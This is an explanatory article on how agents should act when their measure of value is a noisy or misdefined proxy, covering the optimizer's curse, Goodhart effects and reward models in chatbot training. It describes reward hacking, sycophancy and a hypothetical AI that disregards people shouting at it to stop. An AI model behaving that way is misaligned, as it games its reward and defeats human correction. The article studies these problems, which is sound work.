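# How an agent should act when its measure of value is uncertain

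## What does it mean for an agent to be uncertain about its own measure of value?

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses between actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a charity, a company or a computer program. A common method is to estimate how good each action would be and take the one with the highest estimate. These estimates are rarely exact. A charity judges a programme by a pilot study, an employer judges applicants by an interview, and engineers train a chatbot using a computed score that stands in for people's opinion of its answers. The agent is then uncertain both about what its action will cause and about how well its measure of value captures the worth of the result. Decision theorists, statisticians and AI researchers have all studied the second uncertainty, and they disagree about how much an agent that is aware of it should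 change what it does.

True value (V) is what the designer or the agent wants an action to achieve. A proxy (U) is the measurable stand-in that the agent optimises instead. The letters follow *New paper* (2018), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, that announced a classification of the ways proxies fail. One of its examples is height as a proxy for basketball skill. Taller people tend to play better, but a random seven-footer is probably much worse than the best player, who is much shorter.

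Measurement error is an option's proxy value minus its true value, U − V. An option worth 6 points that scores 9 has an error of +3. The subtraction only makes sense when both values are in the same units, so one would first have to convert height into predicted skill. In AI research, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines the same difference, proxy reward minus true reward, as the "reward gap". *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats the true reward as a random quantity because the agent does not know it, and describes how an agent could infer a proxy from a record of choices between pairs of possible histories.

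Expected value is the average of an action's possible values, each weighted by its probability. An action with a 30% chance of scoring 10 points and a 70% chance of scoring none has an expected value of 3 points.

In reinforcement learning, an agent improves by trial and error. After each action it receives a reward, a number for how desirable the action or its result was. Its policy is the rule that picks an action in each situation, and training adjusts the policy to collect more reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with a thermostat. The situation is the room temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within 2 degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat switches the heater on and off at random, but after many rounds it settles on a sensible policy, such as heating whenever the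 room is below 70°F. Even here the reward is arguably a proxy, because it is based on temperature and what the household wants is comfort.

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so the developers of chatbots learn the reward from people. A reward model is a trained model that predicts how people would rate an output. In the usual method, as Lambert describes it, people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers then fit a model that gives each answer a score r, such that the probability of people preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is

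1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 points means about 88%. Because only the difference matters, adding 100 to every score would change none of the predictions, and a score of 7 means nothing without the scores of other answers to the same prompt. In the last step, the developers use reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists as the method's first limitation that reward models are "proxies, not ground truth".

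### Three sources of error

A score can mislead because a single reading was noisy, because too little data lies behind it, or because it measures the wrong thing.

If the thermostat has a cheap sensor, its readings will fluctuate around the real temperature. Averaging reduces this noise. If the errors are independent and centred on zero, the average of n readings has a typical error smaller by a factor of √n, so the average of a hundred readings is ten times as accurate as one reading. Tests of language models are noisy in much the same way, because the models choose their words partly at random. Olmo 3's developers measured how much the open language model's test scores varied between repeated runs. In the figures Lambert reproduces, the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) was 1.48 points on the noisiest benchmark and 0.16 on the steadiest. One coding benchmark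 was noisy when run once, but the average of ten runs was among the steadiest scores.

Repeating a measurement does not reduce an error caused by too little data. If a reward model's training data contained very few legal questions, the model must extrapolate when it scores a legal answer. It will give the same answer the same score every time, but this consistency is not evidence that the score is accurate. More data removes this error only if it covers similar cases, which in this example means more human comparisons of legal answers.

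When the proxy measures the wrong thing, more data of the same kind does not help. Lambert notes that people who judge answers quickly often prefer longer ones, which can feel more thorough or trustworthy, and that models trained on their choices become wordy. If the designer wanted good answers rather than long ones, another million comparisons by the same raters would only make the reward model match their preferences more closely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists sycophancy as a failure of the same type, caused by raters' choices rewarding agreement.

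A reward model can also learn preferences that its raters do not have. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) isolated superficial features of answers and compared reward models' preferences with people's. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. On average, the features had a correlation of +0.36 with the trained models' preferences and −0.12 with people's, so people mildly disliked what the models favoured. The researchers traced the fault to patterns in the training data. To address this, they added pairs chosen to expose the fault, in which the answer with the suspect feature is marked as the worse one.

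Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, illustrates the point with a toy case. A hidden switch is set to 0 or 1 with equal probability. In the first situation, every observation is a fair coin flip unrelated to the switch. In the second, every observation equals the switch. Someone who has collected a billion observations in the first situation knows no more about the second than someone who has collected none, while a single observation in the second reveals the switch's position. Young also shows that when only a small fraction of the data is informative, a sample is of almost no use until it is large enough to contain, on average, about one informative observation.

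Researchers often divide uncertainty into chance (aleatoric) and ignorance (epistemic), and define ignorance as the part that more data removes. In Young's example, the uncertainty is ignorance, since anyone who knew the position of the switch would have none, but more of the same data never reduces it. Young therefore distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty: chance, the kind that more of the same data removes, and the kind that only data from another source removes. When a proxy measures the wrong thing, the resulting uncertainty is usually of the third kind, if any available data would expose the error at all.

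Others had already found the two kinds of uncertainty hard to separate. The survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) warns that a change of context can turn one kind into the other. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes a dispute over the error that remains, even with infinite data, when a model is the wrong type to represent the truth. Some count this error as irreducible because no data will remove it from that model, while others count it as reducible because one could pick a better model. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) recommends abandoning both terms and starting from the decision at hand and the way the data arise. That seems right for an agent that can choose what to observe. Its reducible uncertainty is whatever uncertainty some further observation, of any kind, could remove.

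An agent may also misjudge how large its own error is. A popular way to estimate uncertainty is to train several copies of a model and measure how much they disagree. But copies trained on the same data can share a mistake, which their disagreement would not reveal. Young proves that under one idealised form of training, the disagreement shrinks to zero while the real uncertainty does not change, and that under another, the disagreement reflects the copies' random starting points and a setting the engineers chose.

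### Can an expected value itself be uncertain?

The answer depends on what "expected value" means. For a strict Bayesian, probabilities are degrees of belief, and an expected value is calculated from them. The agent may be very unsure of V, but its expectation of V is whatever its beliefs imply, say 6 points, and there is no further fact about that number for the agent to be unsure of. For a frequentist, an expected value is the average the agent would get if it took the same action many times. That average is a feature of the world, and an agent with few observations can easily misestimate it.

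The Bayesian still has to explain why some estimates feel shakier than others. Pearl (2013), in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, does so by comparing two coins. The first is an ordinary coin. The second comes from the basement of a crooked gambler, and it has an 80% chance of being fair, a 10% chance of landing heads 60% of the time, and a 10% chance of landing heads 40% of the time. The chance of heads on the next toss is 50% for both coins, and a rational person would bet the same way on either. But the two figures would respond differently to evidence. If the gambler confessed to loading the coin toward heads, the second figure would rise to 60%, whereas hardly anything one is likely to learn would change the first. On this view, being unsure of a probability means that it would shift if certain plausible possibilities turned out to be true. Ordinary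 probability theory is enough to calculate the size of the shift, which for the gambler's coin has a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points. The same reading applies to value. "I expect 6 points, but I'm not sure of the 6" means that some things may well be true that would change the 6 if the agent learned them.

Pearl separates this uncertainty from the prospect of learning anything. Suppose a specialist puts a patient's risk of stomach cancer at 10% before asking any questions. If the patient refuses to answer, the figure will not change, but the specialist has no reason to be more confident in it. An agent can likewise be uncertain about its measure of value and have no means of improving it.

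An agent with limited time and computing power can be uncertain about its measure of value in another sense. The essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* defines the "true" expected value of an option as the figure one would calculate with unlimited time, money and computation. An executive with three months and $50,000 to spend on the analysis can only approximate that figure, and can sensibly ask how far off the approximation is. Even a Bayesian can speak of being uncertain about an expected value in this sense, because real reasoners do not work out everything their beliefs imply.

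These differences are mostly a matter of wording until someone has to act on a score. If a project scores 11 on a test, both a Bayesian and a frequentist would distinguish that score from the project's value. The Bayesian would not expect 11 points from the project just because it scored 11, and the frequentist would attach a margin of error to the score.

### Two projects and six responses

Suppose that an agent can fund one of two projects. It knows from long experience that the values of such projects follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 5 points and a standard deviation of 2. About two thirds of them are therefore worth between 3 and 7 points, and about 95% between 1 and 9. Project A scored 10 on a careful test whose error has a standard deviation of 1. Project B scored 11 on a rough test whose error has a standard deviation of 4. Both tests have normally distributed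 errors that average zero and do not depend on the project's true value. This is a favorable case, because the agent knows all of this and the only source of error is noise of a known size in a single reading.

- Take the scores at face value and fund B, because 11 is more than 10.
- Correct the scores. The corrected estimate is the expected true value of a project given its score, how noisy that score is and what such projects are usually worth; statisticians call it the posterior mean. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, recommend ranking options this way, because the option with the highest raw estimate tends to be worth less than its estimate.
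- Penalise uncertainty, by marking a project down further because its value is poorly known. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* takes this line in machine learning, where it aims to weaken learning wherever the proxy is likely to be far from the true reward.
- Pay to measure better, for example by testing B again before deciding. Whether the test is worth its price depends on the value of information: how much better the agent expects to do, by its own goals, because it can choose after seeing the result.
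- Add an information bonus, by marking B up because funding it would teach the agent more than funding A.
- Optimise less hard, for instance by choosing at random among the projects with good scores instead of insisting on the top one. Developers of chatbots do something comparable with a KL penalty, a cost for moving the model's output distribution away from that of a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. Lambert describes the trade-off: a larger penalty keeps the model closer to its starting point, and a smaller one leaves it freer to chase reward.

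Some of these responses combine easily. One reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* suggests examining the most promising options hardest while research is still possible, then penalising whatever uncertainty remains at the final choice. Other responses conflict. Because B's test was rough, a penalty for uncertainty would lower B's score and a bonus would raise it, so an agent that applied both without knowing why could make an arbitrary choice. All sides accept that the scores contain error, but they disagree about which responses are justified, and when.

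## Why do the options that look best tend to be badly measured?

When an agent compares projects A and B, a high score is partly evidence that a project is good and partly evidence that its test erred upward. An agent that simply funds the highest score therefore tends to pick projects whose tests overestimated their value. Smith and Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse. It is closely related to the winner's curse in auction theory, in which the winning bidder is likely to have overestimated the item's value.

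The curse arises even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its error averages zero. Write each option's score U as its true value V plus an error. Then

average of the highest U ≥ highest V ≥ average V of the option chosen

The highest score is never below the score of the truly best option, and that option's score equals its true value on average. No option has a higher true value than the best one, so the winning score is on average at least as high as the winner's true value. It is strictly higher on average whenever the errors are large enough to change which option wins.

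Smith and Winkler's simplest example, which the EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* page reproduces, has three options that are all worth zero. The estimates of their value have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an agent that picks that option and trusts its estimate will expect 0.85 on average and get zero.

The bias grows slowly with the number of options. With 30 worthless options, the highest estimate averages about two standard deviations, as *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* notes, and with 1,000 it averages about 3.2. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a study of how to select among a language model's answers, states that the largest of N such estimates averages at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations and approaches this limit as N grows.

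Real differences between the options make the bias smaller. Smith and Winkler also considered three options whose true values are evenly spaced. A mistake in their simulation made the original disappointment figures too low, by more than half when the gap is 1. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction gives these results:

| Gap between one option and the next | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
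|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The bias also affects plans that contain several choices. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) describes work on this that he, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu published in 2007, independently of Smith and Winkler. In their problem, chance determines which of many situations the agent faces, and in each situation the agent takes whichever of two options has the higher estimate. If the agent values the plan by averaging those higher estimates, it will systematically overvalue the plan.

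### Does the curse cause bad choices or only disappointment?

Gelman sees the curse as a problem with the forecast. The optimizer may be deciding well, but a naive estimate of the results will be too optimistic. A machine that reported only which of two options is better, and never how good either one is, would make no forecasts for the results to fall short of, yet it might choose exactly as an ordinary optimizer would. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves a related result about best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one to keep. A reward model that ranks all answers correctly is optimal for this purpose, however inaccurate its scores are.

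This defence works if the errors are independent and equally large for every option. Whenever a worse option beats a better one, swapping their two errors would make the better option win, and the swapped case is exactly as likely as the original. Better options therefore win at least as often as worse ones, and picking the top score does at least as well, on average, as picking at random.

Choosing the option with the highest estimated value can fail when some options are harder to measure than others. Suppose the winner of a raffle may choose one prize. One prize is a book worth 10, and the winner's estimate of its value has an error with standard deviation 1. The others are widgets worth 1 each, and the error in each widget's estimate has standard deviation 4. If there is one widget, the winner takes the book about 98% of the time. If there are 50, the highest widget estimate is 10 on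 average, which equals the book's true value. The winner then chooses a widget nearly half the time, and the average prize is worth about 5.8. With 1,000 widgets, the chance of choosing the book is below 1%. Each estimate is still unbiased, but with so many widgets, at least one is almost always overestimated by enough to look better than the book.

Even so, the raffle winner does better than someone who picks a prize blindly and gets a widget 50 times in 51. People who optimise may be disappointed but often still end up better off than people who don't, which is a common reply to warnings about the curse. But *Goodhart's Curse*, an Arbital article on an idea of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives an example in which optimising leaves the agent worse off. Five actions are worth $10 each, and the agent's estimates of them have errors with a standard deviation of $2. Another five are worth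 −$20 each, and the errors for these have a standard deviation of $100. One of the bad actions has the top estimate about 90% of the time, so an agent that follows the top estimate averages about −$17, while choosing at random would average −$5. Unlike in the raffle, there are enough bad options, with noisy enough estimates, that the agent chooses them more often than it would at random.

Denrell and Liu found in *Top Performers Are Not the Most Impressive When Extreme Performance Indicates Unreliability* (2012) that the highest scorer can be predictably worse than someone who scored lower. The blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains their two models. In one, performance is skill plus random noise. In the other, early successes make later successes more likely. When luck is strong enough in either model, the top performers are on average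 less skilled than those a little below them. This is because extremely skilled people are rare, and moderately skilled people who had extreme luck outnumber them at the top.

For noisy scores, the condition is roughly that reliability varies enough between options and the agent cannot tell which scores are reliable. Suppose, using the numbers for projects A and B, that half of all projects get the careful test and half get the rough one, but the agent doesn't know which test each project got. If the rough test's error has a standard deviation of 4, a project's expected value rises to about 6.7 at a score of 9 and barely changes from there to a score of 13. If the standard deviation is 8, expected value peaks at about 6.6 for scores near 8.5 and falls to 5.6 at a score of 12, because a 12 almost certainly came from the rough test. If every test had the same normally distributed error, a higher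 score would always indicate a better project, however large the error was.

Some evidence of this pattern comes from outside the models. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol compared the earnings of 49,000 Swedish men with their scores on a cognitive test from military service. According to the same blog post, scores rose with earnings through the broad middle of the range, levelled off above about 600,000 kronor a year and dipped slightly at the very top. This fits Denrell and Liu's account but supports it only weakly, since earnings also depend on motivation, social skills and family background, which the test did not measure.

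Whether luck lasts also matters. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) simulated an industry of 50 firms in which the worst-performing tenth failed in each period and new firms replaced them. Half of all entrants were highly skilled. When each firm kept the luck it started with, and that luck was occasionally enormous, the share of highly skilled firms first rose and then fell back to about 50%. Firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be highly skilled than firms that had survived 20. When every firm's luck changed from period to period, the share kept rising, because luck in one period did not help a firm survive the next.

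### Correcting the scores

If the agent knows how reliable each score is, it can allow for it. When true values and errors are both normally distributed, the corrected estimate is

corrected estimate = m + w × (U − m)

Here m is the average value of such options, which the agent knew before seeing the score. The bracket is the surprise, the amount by which the score departs from that average. The weight w is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences:

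w = (variance of true values) / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

The true values of the projects have a standard deviation of 2, and so a variance of 2² = 4. Project A's careful test has an error variance of 1, which gives a weight of 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. Its score of 10 was 5 points above average, so its corrected estimate is 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 9. Project B's rough test has an error variance of 16, which gives a weight of 4/(4 + 16) = 0.2. Its score of 11 was 6 points above average, so its corrected estimate is 5 + 0.2 × 6 = 6.2.

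The order has reversed, and A now leads by 2.8 points. The agent's remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.89 for A and 1.79 for B, so B still has about an 8% chance of being the better project. B would have needed a score above 25 on the rough test to overtake A, and a score that extreme would be a reason to suspect a fault in the test or in the agent's assumptions.

The correction pulls scores toward the average from both sides, so it isn't a penalty on uncertain options. A project that scored 1 on the rough test, for example, would go up to 4.2. Once the agent has corrected the scores, the remaining uncertainty doesn't count for or against either project, though whether it should is a separate dispute.

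Ranking by corrected estimates removes the curse because each estimate is already the average true value of all projects with that score on that test. Picking the highest uses only information that the estimates already include, so the winner is worth, on average, what the agent expects, no matter how many projects it compared. If all the tests were equally reliable, the correction would lower the agent's expectations of the winner without changing the order, and Gelman's reading fits that case best.

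### What the correction needs to get right

To use the formula, the agent must know what such options are usually worth, how much their true values vary and how large the measurement errors are. A would still rank above B if the agent were fairly wrong about any one of these. If only one number changed, B would come out ahead only if the average project were worth more than about 9.7 points instead of 5, true values had a standard deviation above 8.6 instead of 2, or B's test had an error below 1.4 instead of 4.

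The last of these seems the most likely mistake in practice, since people often overrate their own measurements. If the agent believed that B's test was as careful as A's, it would correct B's score to 9.8, fund B and on average receive 6.2. It would also think this choice was justified, because it had already allowed for error. Searching through more options makes this worse. Among thousands of projects, the agent will have badly underestimated the error in some, and those are the ones whose inflated scores stay too high after the correction. Arbital similarly says that a search over a very wide space will find any large flaw in the prior (the agent's beliefs before it sees the scores) or in the estimated error sizes.

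The formula only partly corrects an error that does not average zero if the agent does not know about it. For example, if B's test rewards projects with persuasive managers and the agent does not know this, the formula will treat the effect of a manager's charm on the score as a mixture of real value and noise. Such an error can change the choice if it favours some options over others, whereas an error common to all of them would leave the ranking unchanged.

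How hard these demands are to meet depends on the records available. A company that has run thousands of online experiments can estimate from its own history how much true effects usually vary, but a charity comparing a vaccination programme with a research institute has no such history. One commenter on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good using evidence and calculation, doubted that the correction would work in practice and considered offering a large bounty for remedies that would.

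Choosing a prior involves guesswork, but so does taking scores at face value, which amounts to setting w at 1 for every option, as if the tests were perfect or true values varied without limit. For projects like A and B, that is a worse guess than almost any prior an experienced funder would propose. Critics who conclude that a made-up prior only moves the guesswork to another place still have a point, because when reasonable priors give different rankings, the formula gives no way to choose between them. In those cases, the agent should treat the top places as undecided.

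### Selection among AI systems and their answers

AI developers choose by noisy scores constantly. They test many versions of a model or a prompt and keep the one that did best, and some systems now run this process on themselves. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyses such loops, in which a system tries several candidate changes per round and commits to the one with the best measured gain. On fresh test data, the paper shows, the winner's measured gain exceeds its true gain on average by

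(1 − h²) × σ × κ

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured gains, κ is the average of the largest of K draws from a standard bell curve, K is the number of candidates, and h² is the share of variation in the measured gains that is real. The last quantity is the weight w under another name, borrowed from animal breeding, where it indicates how much of a prize cow's superiority her calves will inherit. For example, suppose that ten candidates have measured gains with a standard deviation of 2 points, and a quarter of the variance is real. The winner will on average measure 3.1 points better than the typical candidate and actually be about 0.8 points better.

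Accepting every change that measures as an improvement can let in harmful changes, as well as exaggerate gains. The same paper gives the example of a change that does harm of size e, measured with an error whose standard deviation is also e. The change passes the test about 16% of the time. When it does, the error averages 1.53e, so the system records a gain of about half of e when the change actually caused a loss of e. In a loop where most proposals are harmful, many of the accepted changes could be of this type.

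Selection can also make a search look more wasteful than it was. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) studied automatic prompt optimisation, in which a program searches for instructions that make a language model better at a task, in this case detecting toxic text in several languages. The researchers asked whether the optimizer had discarded better prompts than the one it finally chose. Comparing the final prompt with the highest-scoring discarded one would suggest that it had, because the best of 5 to 17 noisy scores is biased upward. The researchers therefore picked the best prompt on one half of the test data and compared it with the final prompt on the other half, averaging over 200 ways of splitting the data. Across 12 runs, the estimated loss was −0.001 on a measure of accuracy, and a loss above 0.011 was outside the margin of error. The result covers one benchmark and one model,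 but the method is general.

Splitting the data requires no prior, because luck on the first half does not carry over to the second. The second half gives an unbiased estimate of the winner's value, but it does not correct the choice of winner. If unequal noise led the agent to choose the wrong candidate on the first half, the agent will learn that this candidate is worse than it looked, but not which rejected candidate was better. To find that out, it would have to retest the others too.

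### Goodhart's Curse

So far the agent has had the right goal but measured it poorly. Yudkowsky extended the argument to agents whose goal is itself wrong. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Yudkowsky's "Goodhart's Curse" combines this law with the optimizer's curse: an agent that optimises a proxy U hard enough will tend to find the places where U lies far above the true value V. This can happen even if the agent isn't looking for loopholes, because an upward error is one of the ways U can be very high. A more capable agent searches more possibilities, so there are more errors for it to find.

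Having the agent treat U as an uncertain estimate and correct it, as with the two projects, solves only part of the problem. Arbital argues that the designers must then formally define what U is an estimate of. Call that definition T. As the agent learns, U will approach T, and the optimizer's curse caused by the difference between them will fade. The gap between T and V will remain, because it comes from the designers' mistake in defining T, and the agent has no reason to see it as an error.

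Arbital illustrates this with an AI whose designers define human values by some relation to human brains. At first the AI knows little about brains, so it is careful and treats people's objections as evidence about what the definition implies. Later it scans a brain in detail and works out that, under the definition, the best outcome is to give everyone heroin. People shout at it to stop, but it already knows what the definition implies, so their objections give it no new evidence and its uncertainty no longer protects them.

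A small calculation in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows how a misdefined goal differs from a noisy one. There are five possible outputs, each with a fixed true reward and a fixed proxy score, so no measurement varies by chance. Drawing one output at random yields an average true reward of about 0.31. Drawing n outputs and keeping the one with the highest proxy score at first raises this to about 0.68, because the proxy is right about most of the outputs. As n grows further, up to 4,096, the true reward falls toward 0.10, because the output kept is increasingly likely to be a rare, poor one that the proxy rates highest. Under a second proxy, selection lowers the true reward from the start. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that developers cannot locate the turning point in advance, so there should be a principled limit on how hard they optimise general-purpose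 AI.

Not every imperfect proxy behaves like this. Arbital credits the researcher Scott Garrabrant with a counterexample in which proxy and true value are correlated and jointly follow a normal distribution. The option with the highest proxy score will be worth less than its score suggests, but it is still the best choice and will probably be very good. The same is true when all projects are measured with the same test, because the corrected estimate rises more slowly than the score but never falls as the score increases.

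Others object that the argument proves too much. A person's concern for a brother is also an imperfect copy of what the brother wants, yet few people expect that growing wiser would lead them to ruin his life. And an agent that understands Goodhart's Curse could choose not to search through a trillion plans for the one with the highest score. Arbital lists such "mild optimization" as a promising line of research but warns that a flawed definition of mildness could contain loopholes. It also concedes that nobody had yet convincingly set out the exact conditions under which the curse applies, although a reader's comment below the article reports progress. The argument is therefore a reason to distrust very high scores on an imperfectly defined goal, but it does not show that every small error in a goal leads to disaster.

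## What happens when a proxy is optimised hard?

The outcome depends on why the proxy differs from true value. With some kinds of error, harder optimisation keeps producing better results, though not as good as their scores indicate. With others, the gains gradually disappear, or the agent ends up worse off than before it started optimising.

Optimising a proxy can weaken or break its link to true value. This is called a Goodhart effect. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms that can cause it.

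- Regressional: the proxy is true value plus noise, so a high score partly reflects lucky noise. Project B's score of 11 on a rough test is an example, and the optimizer's curse is the disappointment that follows.
- Extremal: the search reaches conditions unlike those in which the proxy proved reliable. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for, so anyone who predicts damage from its readings will go most wrong in the worst storms.
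- Causal: the agent's own action breaks the link. Wind speed is a good guide to where a windmill will produce power, but a company that fills a windy valley with windmills will slow the wind there.
- Adversarial: somebody else exploits the proxy for their own ends. In a well-known story, which may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

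Better statistics help most with regressional error. Manheim and Garrabrant regard it as unavoidable, since every inexact measure has some, but an agent that knows the size of the noise can correct its scores. Statistics can also fix an extremal failure if the model was too simple or learned from too few cases, but data about extreme options are scarce until someone starts choosing them. To foresee a causal failure, the agent has to know what its action will change, and wind records from before anyone built windmills don't show how much windmills slow the wind. When people are gaming a measure, a better statistic may only give them a new target, so changing what they gain from gaming it is more promising.

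### Light and heavy tails

Noise that is independent of true value can do more damage than the bell-curve examples suggest. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses a proxy U = V + X, where V is true value and X is this noise. The results depend on how quickly large errors become rare.

Large errors become rare very quickly under a normal distribution, which has a light tail. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the errors that reach 4 standard deviations also reach 5, and only about 1 in 40,000 of those that reach 10 also reach 11. When the tail is heavy, an error that is already large could easily be larger still. For example, if the chance of an error exceeding x is 1/x³ for any x above 1, about half of the errors above 4 also exceed 5, and 93% of those above 40 also exceed 41. Formally, a tail is heavy if it shrinks more slowly than every exponential curve. Financial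 returns are a familiar example.

Suppose that the agent picks at random among all options that score at least t, and then keeps raising t. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average true value of its picks rises without limit if

- V and X are independent,
- V has a finite average and no upper bound, and
- the chance of an error above t + 1, divided by the chance of an error above t, shrinks to zero as t grows.

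They also prove that the average true value of its picks approaches the average of all options, as if the agent had not selected at all, if

- V and X are independent and V has a finite average,
- X is "subexponential", which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed and means roughly that when two independent errors have a huge sum, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it, and
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X: for some power p above 1, tᵖ × P(V > t) / P(X > t) shrinks to zero as t grows.

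The earlier projects, whose true values average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, can illustrate both results. Suppose that two tests have errors with the same standard deviation, 1.73, but the errors of one are normal and those of the other are heavy-tailed (a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose tail eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/x³). A project's corrected estimate is then:

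| Score | Normal error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7.3 | 7.7 |
| 11 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| 15 | 10.7 | 7.1 |
| 20 | 13.6 | 6.2 |
| 40 | 25.0 | 5.5 |

On the heavy-tailed test, the most promising score for a project is about 11. With normal errors, a score of 20 most likely comes from an unusually good project and an unusually lucky test together, because a very large amount of either would be extremely improbable. With heavy-tailed errors, it most likely comes from an ordinary project with one enormous error.

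In this failure, which Kwa and colleagues call "catastrophic Goodhart", selecting by score achieves nothing. But it still does no worse, on average, than picking at random, as long as the error is independent of true value.

A counterexample in the same paper shows how much the independence assumption matters. True values are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Options worth between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and the agent measures all other options perfectly. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value. If the agent measured every option this noisily, an option that scored 20 would be worth 4 on average, and higher scores would indicate still better options. Measuring the best options perfectly makes selection much less useful, because nearly every very high score then belongs to a mediocre option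 with a huge error. The average true value of the selected options stays below 1 however high the threshold. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it should be 1, because among the noisily measured options, those worth nearly 1 need the smallest error to pass.)

In practice, a proxy's errors probably do depend on the true value. For example, an ambitious research proposal is more likely than a modest one to be very good or very bad, and it is also harder to judge.

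### Does a KL penalty prevent this?

Developers hope that a KL penalty will keep a chatbot's outputs in the range where its reward model is accurate. The penalty increases with the KL divergence, which is the average, over the trained model's outputs, of the natural logarithm of how many times more probable each output has become. It is measured in nats. Choosing the best of 100 answers gives a KL divergence of about 3.6 nats.

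Kwa and colleagues prove by construction that if rewards under the starting model have a heavy tail, a model can reach any target average reward within any limit on KL divergence from the starting model, however small. Suppose that the chance of a reward above x is 1/x³. The starting model then produces an output with a reward above 1,000 once in a billion times. A model that produces such outputs 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, gains at least 10 points of average reward with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. If it instead produces outputs with rewards above a million once in 100,000 times, it still gains at least 10 points, but the divergence drops to 0.0003 nats. Its behaviour is almost always unchanged, so its average true value hardly changes either, provided that true value is light-tailed. By contrast, if rewards were normal with a standard deviation of 1, no model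 could gain more than 0.55 points with a divergence of 0.15 nats.

The proof shows that such models exist, but training might not find them. Existing reward models may not have heavy tails either. Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models to score tens of thousands of texts, some made of random tokens and some written by a chatbot. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, though one was ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring strings found only very improbable ones. Producing the best of them 1% of the time would raise the KL divergence by about 13 nats and the reward by about 0.02 points.

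Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent, and true value is light-tailed with no upper bound, then true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens. Yet in experiments, true value often falls eventually. They suspect that the errors are not independent, because outputs that exploit a reward model's flaws also tend to be bad in themselves. They allow that a better search might still find heavy tails.

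### Worse than random behaviour

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy study a model in which optimisation can cause actual harm. A designer gives an agent a proxy reward in advance. The agent learns how the world works and then picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The true reward and the proxy reward both depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about.

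The paper defines a catastrophe using two baselines. The "contemporary value" is the best expected true reward of a policy chosen without any information about the world or the designer's wishes. It represents how things stand before anyone uses the AI. The "primordial value" is the best expected true reward that an expert agent gets by optimising a reward function unrelated to what the designer wants. The paper focuses on cases where the primordial value is far lower than the contemporary value. It sets a safety threshold between the two and calls performance below that threshold catastrophic.

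Random behaviour could be much better than skilled pursuit of a random goal, because great harm takes skill. Random actions tend to leave the world as it was, while a skilled agent can achieve its goal even if that goal was chosen at random. The paper gives the example of a humanoid robot. An untrained robot sends arbitrary signals to its joints, falls over and stays there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximised an arbitrary function of its camera images would rearrange the world to produce the right images, and people could not live in most such arrangements.

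The main theorem concerns how much information about the true reward a safe proxy must contain:

bits needed ≥ D / p

Here p is the chance that a fully informed agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the ways the world might be. The outcome used is the one with the highest average. D is the KL divergence, in bits, between two coins. The first lands heads with a probability equal to the safety threshold, and the second with a probability equal to the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. If these probabilities are 0.5 and one in a million, D is about 9 bits. If p is also one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 9 billion bits. A person's choice between two outcomes provides at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 9 billion such choices.

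A simplified case shows why we divide by p. Suppose the outcomes fall into a billion groups and only one group will turn out to be attainable, but the designer doesn't know which. The proxy must then rank a good outcome at the top of nearly every group, which takes about 9 bits per group. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing even one realistic outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of such outcomes.

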